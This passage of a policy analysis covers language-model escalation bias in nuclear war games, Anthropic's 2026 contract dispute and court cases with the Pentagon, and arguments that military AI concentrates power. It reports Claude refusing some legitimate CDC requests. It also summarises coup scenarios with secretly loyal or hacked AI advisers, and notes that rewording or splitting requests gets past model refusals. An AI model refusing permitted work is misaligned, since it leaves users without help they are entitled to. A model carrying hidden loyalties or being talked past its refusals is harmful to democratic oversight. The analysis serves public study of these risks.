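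Jensen and colleagues have no answers from human experts to the same nuclear questions, so it is unclear whether 8 or 23 per cent is high. None of these experiments measured whether a model's recommendation changed a real decision-maker's decision. They also tested general-purpose models, not military versions with their own instructions and documents. Many of the models already have successors, and GPT-5.2's choices are a poor guide to those of GPT-6.2 Astra.

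### What reaches the leader

Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that uses models to draft operations plans and test them in automated war games, initially for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. If the same model writes a plan and then plays the enemy in the test, any bias towards escalation affects both the plan and the test. For example, if the model plays every opponent as responding only to force, its own forceful plan will appear to work well.

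A biased adviser can influence a leader through the options it lists, even if she never follows its recommendation. Suppose a president asks for three options and tends to pick the middle one. She picks sanctions when the list is talks, sanctions and a blockade, but picks the blockade when the list is sanctions, a blockade and an air strike. She makes the decision in both cases and may consider it moderate.

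The more questions a staff asks a model, the more likely it is to receive at least one nuclear recommendation. In the benchmark, models advising the United States recommended a nuclear option in 10 per cent of their answers on average. At that rate, a staff that asked 20 separate questions during a crisis would have about an 88 per cent chance of receiving at least one such recommendation, assuming the answers are independent. The real figure would depend on the questions, since the benchmark's scenarios concerned serious crises between armed states. But officials who keep seeing nuclear threats among the options could come to regard them as normal, as Jensen and colleagues also point out.

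A defender can answer that military staffs already prepare forceful options, including nuclear ones, and that a leader should see them. Restraint can also be a mistake. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 repeatedly underestimated how aggressive its opponents would be, and they took advantage of it. An adviser that makes this error could leave a country unprepared for an attack. Elbaum and Panter concede that their escalation score does not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a low score alone does not show that a model gives good advice.

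A leader may find it harder to detect a model's bias than a human adviser's. An experienced president knows which general always favors bombing and discounts that general's advice. A model has no such reputation, and its bias may change with the next version, the language or one sentence in the prompt. The staff could ask several models the same question several times and show the leader all the answers, including the disagreements. This would cost little, though it would slow the process somewhat.

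### Two advisers in one crisis

If both sides use such software, reasonable-looking advice can still lead to disaster. Suppose a crisis begins with border incursions (50 on Payne's ladder), and each side's adviser always recommends going one step above the other's last move. The responses climb through artillery exchanges, a ground advance and general mobilisation to nuclear signalling. The tenth response, when each side has made five moves, is a tactical nuclear strike.

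Payne's games suggest that the outcome depends on which models are paired. When Claude played a copy of itself, the game reached the nuclear steps on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2 against itself lasted the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. One game per pair proves little, but it shows that testing one side's model alone can miss how it will behave against another. Threats usually failed to calm things down. After a choice at 450 or higher, the opponent backed down on the next turn in only 4 of 28 cases.

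Accidents make matters worse because only one side knows they were accidents. In 86 per cent of Payne's games, at least one move went further than the player intended, and the opponent saw only the result. Some models then tried to exploit the impression that they were reckless. In a real crisis, a human leader could call the other side and admit the mistake, if there were time.

A similar problem arises when military staff use a model to predict an enemy's actions. The benchmark tested models' advice to North Korea, not their forecasts of its behaviour. But if the same tendency affects forecasts, an American analyst would get an exaggerated estimate of the risk of a North Korean nuclear strike. Her commander might then raise the alert level, which North Korean officers could interpret as preparation for an attack.

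These chains of events are hypothetical, and people could stop them at any step. The software is most dangerous when both governments have little time and each believes the other's software is faster.

### Who decides on nuclear use

In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues counted seven of the nine nuclear-armed states that had said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and North Korea.

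These pledges rule out a computer that launches missiles by itself, but they do not cover the advice that comes before the decision to launch. A president could keep the pledge and still order a strike because of a model's false warning of an attack. A stronger pledge would also cover the warning and the list of options, for example by requiring people to confirm any sign of an attack from the original sensor data rather than from a model's summary.

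Nuclear and conventional software may become harder to separate. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for connecting its command networks includes nuclear command, control and communications. The strategy also relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information. If the networks share data, an error in a conventional system could reach the people who advise on nuclear weapons, even if the nuclear system contains no language model.

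Other governments also can't check whether a state keeps its pledge, because no instrument can show whether a leader thought for herself or approved a model's draft. By contrast, inspectors under a 1987 treaty that banned one of two outwardly identical Soviet missiles could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. States may also have a reason to leave their pledges vague. Payne cites experimental work suggesting that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible because it reduces human control.

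The pledges also lost some of their support from binding arms control when New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

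## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use

Few binding rules limit what armed forces may do with AI, but a company that sells it can write limits into its contracts. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its language model, Claude, for two purposes. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

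### What the contract allowed

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives a detailed history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

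Under both exclusions, an officer could still ask Claude to summarise reports about a warehouse, rank radar sites or suggest how to attack them, as long as a person decided whether to strike. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said publicly that the company had never objected to any particular military operation.

The limits were written terms that Anthropic has no technical way to enforce, and it can't see what military users ask Claude. For a long time the Pentagon seemed content with this arrangement. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

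### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider rollout of Claude, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two exclusions. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the undisputed account in Lin's order, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

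Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence.

Congress wrote the law on supply-chain risks to guard against sabotage, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in military equipment. The case against Anthropic rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was negotiating with the company. On 4 March, the day the formal notice arrived, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

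The United States attacked Iran the day after Trump's order, and Central Command reportedly used Claude through Maven in the campaign. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic later told the court in Washington that it made no sense to ban Claude as a danger while requiring the company to keep supplying it. The Pentagon could argue in partial response that an army can't safely replace its software on the first day of a war, but using Claude in that war was still an odd risk if officials really feared sabotage.

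### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. OpenAI published parts of the contract, which allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. The models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would keep its technical safeguards running, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked staff memo.

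The Pentagon has more control over OpenAI's limits than over Anthropic's, although the two look similar. If the Pentagon changed its policy to stop requiring human control of a particular weapon, OpenAI's clause would no longer apply to that weapon, while Anthropic's exclusion would apply until the company agreed to change it.

### Two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, which companies must challenge in different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

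| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 2010 law on supply-chain risk | 2018 law on procurement security |
| First decision | 26 March: blocked the designation and the wider bans | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main decision | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes |

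The spring decisions differed more in tone than in effect. Lin called the government's conduct "Orwellian", while the Washington judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with wartime military purchases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). Both orders could apply at once because they concerned different designations. Lin's order protected Anthropic's business with other agencies and its unrelated business with contractors, but the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own systems.

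In August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon had accepted the same exclusions for two years, and nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. In his memo, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Lin also noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, in sensitive areas. Government lawyers conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with the company.

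The majority on the Washington court, by contrast, thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

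Henderson's reading fits the purpose of the law better. A saboteur hides what he is doing, but Anthropic told the Pentagon what it would not allow and offered to help it move to another supplier. The majority's best point is the practical one that software can endanger an operation by refusing a task, even if its maker means no harm.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

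Lin ruled on retaliation, fair procedure and the limits of a procurement law, and she stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. The Washington majority ruled that Hegseth had enough reason to exclude Claude and left him and the president to weigh the risks. Neither court decided whether a language model is safe enough to control a weapon or whether an army may use one to rank targets, and neither ruling depended on how well Claude finds targets.

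### Who should decide

The Pentagon's main argument is democratic, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. If Amodei can forbid one lawful use of Claude, executives at other companies can forbid other uses of their own software, and what the armed forces can do will depend on whose software they bought. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military.

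Michael gave the court an example, testifying that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its exclusions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its usage terms. But even if nobody intended a veto, an exception that depends on a phone call is a bad design, because a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer.

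Anthropic's best reply is that a seller's terms are not a veto if the buyer can go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. But switching would have been hard in February, because until May the Pentagon had authorised only one supplier of frontier models for its most secret networks.

The Pentagon says that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the exclusions would have changed little in practice. The Pentagon could still reasonably object to the principle, and Anthropic could reasonably doubt that later officials would share that intention.

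"All lawful uses" also leaves open who decides what is lawful. Courts rarely review a strike or a classified programme beforehand, so the decision usually falls to the government's own lawyers, and the Pentagon under Hegseth had fired the military's most senior lawyers. An elected government has a much better claim than a company to set the rules for war, though that claim is strongest when the legislature has written the rules and someone outside the Pentagon can check that the Pentagon follows them.

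### Reliability and the fear of refusal

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. His caution is supported by research showing that language models drop caveats, side with their users and sometimes give opposite answers to the same question about nuclear use. But if a future model made fewer fatal mistakes than soldiers do, the reliability objection would no longer apply, and Anthropic would need another reason to keep excluding this use.

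The Pentagon also has a safety argument. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. The government's lawyers then said their actual concern was that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it.

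The Washington majority's concern applies even without remote access, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request even if its maker never changes it after training. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

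An unexpected refusal during a battle could kill people, so the danger is serious. But refusals come from the model's training, so deleting two clauses from a contract would not prevent them. The Pentagon could reduce the danger by testing Claude on the tasks planned for it and keeping a second system ready, precautions it needs with any supplier.

In July, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. If they are right, the Pentagon can't examine a model well enough to find sabotage, and it will also struggle to find ordinary errors, such as one that puts a bakery on a target list. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so its argument supports caution about every language model used in targeting, including those from suppliers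 that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

### Surveillance with lawful data

Anthropic gives a different reason for its second exclusion, arguing that the law has fallen behind the technology. Amodei wrote to Michael that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

US government agencies can buy some kinds of personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. One record might show that a woman's phone was near a clinic on Tuesday, another that it was at a protest on Saturday, and a third that she gave money to a campaign. Each record may be lawful to hold and reveal little on its own, but combined they can reveal her health, politics and friends.

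Until recently, the work of compiling such a file protected most people. If each file took an analyst four hours, files on all 260 million American adults would take 520,000 analysts a full year. If a language model could compile each one for ten cents, they would cost $26 million in total. This practical barrier was never part of the law, so it could disappear without any legal change.

Errors would make this worse. If 2,600 of those adults were planning violence, a program that found all of them but wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 260,000 innocent people. Only about 1 per cent of the people it flagged would be planning violence. Better software would not remove the main objection, because a government that accurately knows every citizen's politics can use that knowledge to intimidate its critics.

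The Pentagon can reply that "all lawful uses" already excludes illegal surveillance, and that if the law is out of date, Congress should change it. Congress is certainly the right body to do so, because a contract binds only one supplier and the two sides could disagree about how many people must be watched before surveillance counts as "mass". But until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few remaining obstacles to mass surveillance.

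The exclusion also protects only Americans. Lavender reportedly used phone records and other personal data to score everyone in Gaza. Neither of Anthropic's exclusions would clearly prevent an army from using Claude similarly on a foreign population, as long as officers approved the strikes.

### A line drawn at full autonomy

Rosa Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law, thinks that both sides were arguing about the wrong limit. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar writes that a ban on fully autonomous weapons may be ethically valuable but seems to treat a person's approval as the central safeguard. The military offers the public the same reassurance. According to Fox News, it confirmed using "advanced AI tools" against Iran and said that humans make the final decisions.

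Villar distinguishes human control from human judgement. An officer has control if no weapon fires without her command. She exercises judgement only if she can work out for herself whether the target is lawful, which often depends on context, such as what a person is doing at the time.

With an autonomous weapon, people make this judgement in general terms, before they know the circumstances. Villar argues that decision support damages judgement differently. The software selects certain features of the data as relevant, though they may not be the ones that matter in law, and turns them into a target ready for approval. The officer sees the target without the context that gave the data meaning. Villar concludes that decision support can undermine judgement as much as an autonomous weapon can, while the officer's approval makes the system look legitimate.

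She objects to programs that produce targets, but she does not want to ban AI from warfare. In her view, a program that only displays information leaves judgement intact, because the officer still decides what the information means and who might be a target.

This fits the reported use of Lavender, in which officers spent about 20 seconds on each name. But Villar goes too far when she says that such systems prevent people from understanding the context. An analyst with an afternoon, the original intercepts and permission to say no can recover much of that context. Whether the analyst does so depends mostly on their workload and commander.

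Villar's distinction between displaying information and producing targets is also hard to apply to a language model, because its summary may steer an officer towards certain buildings without naming any targets. Published accounts disagree about whether Claude recommended targets in Iran, and the answer would matter a great deal in Villar's view.

Anthropic could fairly say that it never claimed human approval was enough. It said that Claude was not reliable enough to act alone, which is compatible with wanting much better checks on its advice. But if a model is too unreliable to choose targets by itself, the safety of its advice depends on how carefully a person checks it. Anthropic's terms would still let an officer approve an attack on a wrongly marked building after a careless check, even though Claude could not carry out that attack by itself.

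A supplier's contract could instead require that whoever approves a target has seen the original evidence, not just a list to sign, and has had a minimum time to study it. This requirement would answer much of Villar's criticism, but Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, so it would have to rely on the Pentagon's word that officers were complying.

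## The argument that military AI concentrates power

Anthropic's terms limited what the Pentagon could do with one model. An older limit on misusing an army is that a leader needs many people to help, and some may refuse. Critics fear that AI will weaken this limit by doing those people's work.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991 senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow. They had already confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, the largest Soviet republic, held out in the Russian parliament building. Some tank crews switched to his side on the first day.

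The plotters planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August. Commanders who scouted it warned that an assault would kill many people, and General Alexander Lebed reportedly told the defenders when to expect the attack. The KGB's special forces never attacked, though accounts differ on whether anyone gave them a final order. The next day the army withdrew and the coup collapsed.

Few of these people openly disobeyed. The commanders who scouted the building did ordinary staff work, estimating casualties and telling their superiors that the plan was bad. Lebed leaked the plan to the other side. Decision-support software can take over much of this staff work, and it does not leak plans as he did.

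### The coup scenario

The fullest version of the argument is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They start from the same premise, that even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can all withhold their help. Their scenario assumes future AI that is better than top human experts at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots in place of soldiers. A leader with such AI could do without most human helpers.

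The AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader. A head of state could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military systems obey him, and in a crisis the army might deploy them before anyone has decided what they should do if his orders break the law. The systems might instead be secretly loyal to someone else, most likely the head of the company that built them, and behave normally in the army's tests. Or a few people might keep the best models to themselves and use them to outplan or hack everyone else.

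One of the report's stories, set in 2030, combines all of these. The US government merges advanced AI development into a single project under Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him, and has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every later model. The army starts using these models to run its drones and tanks. Outside inspectors can't find the loyalty because Reeves's project is so far ahead of them. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

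Nobody has attempted anything like this, so the argument has no inquiries or witnesses to support it, unlike the arguments about Patriot and Minab. Forethought conceded in April 2025 that the scenario needed far more capable AI than existed then, and that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would have been very difficult. The scenario also depends on fully autonomous weapons.

In another of the stories, the AI only gives advice. An army's officers have come to rely on AI for strategy, and most of them use the same system because it is better than its rivals. A few senior officers hack it so that it tells everyone at once that a coup has broad support in the military and has already succeeded. Hardly anyone resists. Coups often succeed by making resistance look pointless, which makes this story more plausible. In Moscow, commanders knew that others were hesitating too, but a compromised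 AI adviser could have told each of them that he was the only one hesitating.

### The staff who see the whole plan

Suppose a president wants the army to arrest the organisers of a lawful strike and claims they are terrorists. Analysts have to identify the organisers and find their addresses, planners have to choose the units and routes, and lawyers have to write an opinion that makes the arrests look legal. Any of these people could object, work slowly, or call a journalist. If software produces the list, the plan and the legal opinion, a handful of aides could prepare the arrests in an afternoon.

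Unlike in the story about Reeves, soldiers still have to make the arrests. They can also refuse, and they generally have a legal duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders. But the software has replaced the analysts, who were best placed to notice what the operation was for. A soldier at the door has only a name, an address and a file that describes a terrorist suspect, and he can't see that all 500 people on the list belong to the same union.

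*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, whose access controls can restrict what each user sees according to role or clearance. Armies need these controls to protect secrets and to share a system with allies. They would also let whoever sets the permissions hide an operation from anyone likely to object.

### Where the figure of 20 people comes from

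The claim that about 20 people with Maven matched some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq comes from a short passage in Probasco's study. She compares the corps' targeting cell with the 2003 "time-critical targeting cell", which she says "benefitted from" the larger staff.

No footnote supports either number, and the study doesn't explain how anyone measured performance. It draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and on one exercise the researchers attended in June 2023, so the numbers probably came from someone close to the programme. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* repeated the claim the same month, but changed "benefitted from" to "used", which makes it sound as if all 2,000 worked in the cell.

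The 2,000 people probably didn't all work in the cell, which handled targets that appeared at short notice. The U.S. Air Force's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility* gives the example of a B-1 bomber that was returning from a planned mission when it was ordered to strike a leadership target elsewhere in Iraq. The figure of 2,000 may include everyone at the headquarters that ran the whole air war. If so, the comparison is between one office with Maven and an entire headquarters without it.

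The figure of 20 people also excludes many on whom Maven depends. At least 21 companies worked on the system, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. The exercises also used practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell was fighting a war.

Software that picks out images for analysts and passes requests up the chain of command surely saves labour. But the real ratio could be much smaller than 100 to 1, so the figure is better treated as an anecdote than as a basis for predicting how many potential objectors an army will lose.

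The time each person has to make a decision may matter as much as the number of people. Army leaders hope for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which is very little time to notice that an order is unlawful. But a small team isn't necessarily docile. Probasco reports that the corps' soldiers switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling.

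### A 1 per cent chance of refusal

Suppose each person who receives an unlawful order has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of 20 people refuses is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Among 2,000 people, at least one refusal is almost certain, and on average there would be 20.

This is the argument at its simplest, and it changes a lot under other assumptions.

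| Assumption | Chance that 20 people stop the order | Chance that 2,000 people stop it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each person refuses independently 1% of the time, and one refusal is enough | 18% | almost 100% |
| Nine orders in ten seem fine to everyone; for the tenth, each person has a 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough | 9% | 10% |
| Each person refuses independently 1% of the time, but 5% of the staff must refuse | 18% | almost 0% |

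The second row accounts for people in one headquarters hearing the same explanation from the same commander and watching how their colleagues react. Each person's chance of refusing still averages 1 per cent, but having a hundred times as many people barely raises the chance that anyone refuses, because they tend to be persuaded or alarmed together.

In the third row, the larger staff is the weaker check on the commander. A commander can usually replace one officer who refuses, so an order may fail only if a sizeable share of the staff resist. If that share is 5 per cent, one refusal is enough in a team of 20, while a staff of 2,000 would need 100 refusals and could expect about 20.

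One person can leak a plan even if everyone else keeps quiet, so the size of a staff matters most for secrecy. A president who needs 2,000 people to prepare the arrest of strike organisers will struggle to keep the plan out of the newspapers.

The calculation also gives every refusal equal weight, although a tank commander's matters more than a clerk's. And a leader can choose whom to ask. If he picks 20 loyal aides who would each refuse only 0.1 per cent of the time, the chance of any refusal falls to 2 per cent. Finding 2,000 such people would be much harder. On the other hand, someone in a team of 20 can't easily assume that a colleague will speak up, so she may feel more responsible than she would in a larger group.

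### One platform and few suppliers

The more staff work an army does with software, the more it depends on the software's suppliers. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. The Pentagon is extending it to all its commands and to the National Guard Bureau, whose forces also operate inside the United States. The Marine Corps expanded its Maven licences on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

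Besides replacing many older data-analysis tools, Maven now helps with logistics, force readiness and budgeting, as Edwards (2026) writes in *Cameron Stanley*.

Twice as many people can now use the system as at the start of the year, which in one sense spreads power. But Palantir is the main software supplier for the platform they all use. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that in 2025 the US Army merged all 75 of its Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

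Palantir is still a small defence contractor, with defence revenue of $903 million in 2025, about 1 per cent of what Lockheed Martin, the largest contractor, took in. It has more influence than its revenue suggests because other companies' products depend on its software. The drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI rely on Palantir for key components, and Anthropic supplied Claude to the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. A few large firms have long dominated the defence industry, and Toh and Ayoub worry that AI will replace one form of market concentration with another.

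Such a platform is hard to leave even if the contract allows it. To switch, an army would have to move its data, retrain its officers, reconnect every other company's tools, and run both systems until the new one worked. Few commanders would agree to that during a war. A supplier in this position can charge more, and Congress has made overcharging harder to detect. Toh and Ayoub note that contractors once had to certify their costs on contracts above $100,000 when competition could not keep prices down. By 2025 the threshold had risen to $10 million.

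Suppliers also have a say in policy. In 2025 the Army commissioned four executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise on AI. The Army says the four will have no part in its contracts with private companies. Ayoub told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that leading AI companies portray too much regulation as a danger to national security.

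A company that overcharges and lobbies well is very different from Nathan Reeves, but the coup scenario is relevant because a change to one platform could alter what 100,000 people see. If someone inside the supplier made such a change for their own ends and the Pentagon's testers missed it, officers would have few other systems to check the platform against.

The Pentagon replies that it now buys from many companies. According to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven AI suppliers to prevent "AI vendor lock". It can also change suppliers. After breaking with Anthropic in February, it expected to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

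But those language models are only one component of the platform. Replacing Claude took more than half a year, and replacing the platform would presumably take longer. A choice of seven models doesn't help much if the officer has to use all of them through the same company's software.

Maven's history shows that an army can avoid some of this dependence. According to Probasco, the programme in its early years at times had two companies competing on the user interface, two on cloud services and several on image recognition. It also brought in and dropped suppliers. Palantir later became the main supplier of the interface and of the software that moves work between users.

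Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several independent providers, so that no single company can corrupt all of it. It also wants suppliers to write limits on government use into their contracts. These aims conflict, because a government with many suppliers can turn to another when one refuses, as the Pentagon did after its break with Anthropic. Contract limits would restrain a government more if all the suppliers insisted on the same ones, but companies agreeing among themselves on what an elected government may do would also be a problem.

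### Would people have refused anyway?

Autocrats have found plenty of willing staff without AI. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions. In many countries human refusal has been a poor safeguard, so software could hardly weaken that safeguard much further.

Forethought accepts this history but points out that mature democracies rarely see even attempted coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be. The safeguard works best in those countries, so they have the most to lose if it weakens. The history also suggests that software that advises officers is more worrying than software that replaces planners, because a few battalions succeed when the rest of the army stays out of it. Replacing planners doesn't persuade the rest to stay out, but an AI adviser might do so by telling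 every officer that the coup has already succeeded.

Defenders of the technology can add that software leaves better evidence than people do. Human witnesses forget things or protect their friends, but a system that records each user's searches and changes to a list lets an investigator quickly find out who looked up the strike organisers. This only works if someone outside the chain of command can read the records and the people under suspicion can't delete them. The American military could not say whether Maven had played a part in the airstrike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, which casts doubt on its records. Logs also help mostly after the fact, when a successful plotter may control the investigation, whereas an analyst who calls a journalist can stop the arrests before they happen.

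Tighter central control may also protect elected governments from their own officers. In 1914 dozens of British cavalry officers in Ireland said they would rather accept dismissal than enforce the government's plan for Irish self-rule in Ulster. They obtained a written assurance that they would not have to, though the cabinet later disowned it. Officers who refuse orders can block a lawful policy as easily as a coup, and a staff of 2,000 will usually include someone who objects to a legitimate order. A general would also find it harder to deceive a minister who can see on a screen what every unit is doing.

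This argument works when the threat comes from the generals, but it fails when the threat comes from the top, as in Moscow, where the defence minister was one of the plotters. Central control strengthens whoever holds it, including a president who has lost an election and wants to stay in office.

### Models that refuse

Engineers could try to train software to refuse orders that the people it replaces might have refused. Forethought proposes that developers train models to follow the law and reject requests for help with a coup. It notes that current military systems follow instructions and leave their operators responsible for legality.

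When decision-support software refuses a task, the effect is less drastic than when an armed robot refuses, because people can still do the work themselves. If a model won't plan arrests for someone trying to seize power, that person has to assemble a human staff, who might object or leak the plan. If the model wrongly rejects an officer's lawful order, the officer loses some time. Both points assume that the army has kept enough trained people to do the work.

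The harder problem is who decides what the model should refuse. Suppose an election result is disputed. The president cites an emergency law and tells the army to take custody of the ballot boxes in three states. Leaders in Congress call the order illegal, no court has ruled on it, and an officer asks a model to plan the operation.

Forethought considers several ways to settle such cases and finds a danger in each. If the model follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, a company or ministry gains power that nobody voted to give it. If the model obeys a committee or court, that body could stage a coup itself. Soldiers today would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the right to run the country, but a perfectly obedient model would not. If the model relies on its own interpretation of the rules, someone may find a loophole that the rule-writers never imagined. Forethought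 mainly advises testing models beforehand on as many strange cases as possible, which should prevent some disasters but still requires someone to decide which answers are correct.

A plotter can also disguise the request by asking for addresses in one conversation and for transport in another, so that neither looks suspicious. Or he might keep rewording a refused request. If a model refuses 99 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting help at least once. A human planner would remember the first request and be more suspicious of the second. Because copies of a model share the same training, wording that gets past one copy will probably get past the others.

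An AI system's refusal to help with a coup is therefore much more useful if someone hears about it. Forethought recommends that systems alert independent people when a user asks for such help, and that representatives of all major parties have access to information about how the government uses AI. An alert sent to legislators from both parties would do some of what Lebed's warning reportedly did in Moscow. Such alerts would sometimes be false alarms, because planning a defence against a coup can look much like planning one.

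Armies have a reason to resist models that can refuse orders, because a refusal at the wrong moment can get soldiers killed. Limiting refusals to a short list of requests would reduce that danger. A crew defending a base from missiles never needs a plan to arrest members of the legislature or seize ballot boxes, so a model could refuse those requests without getting in the crew's way. The legislature could write the list, which would be more democratic than leaving it to a software company or to the president whose orders the model might have to refuse.

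## Rules for decision support: what exists and what is proposed

The United States has detailed rules for weapons that select their own targets, but few for software that recommends targets to an officer. After the strike on the school at Minab, senators, researchers and campaign groups pressed for rules to close this gap. Meanwhile, the Trump administration was removing requirements it thought slowed the adoption of AI.

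### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has governed autonomy in American weapons since 2012, and the Pentagon rewrote it in January 2023. The directive prohibits no particular weapon but "lays out requirements", according to Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office behind the rewrite and co-wrote the paper on the aircraft-identification experiments (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2023).

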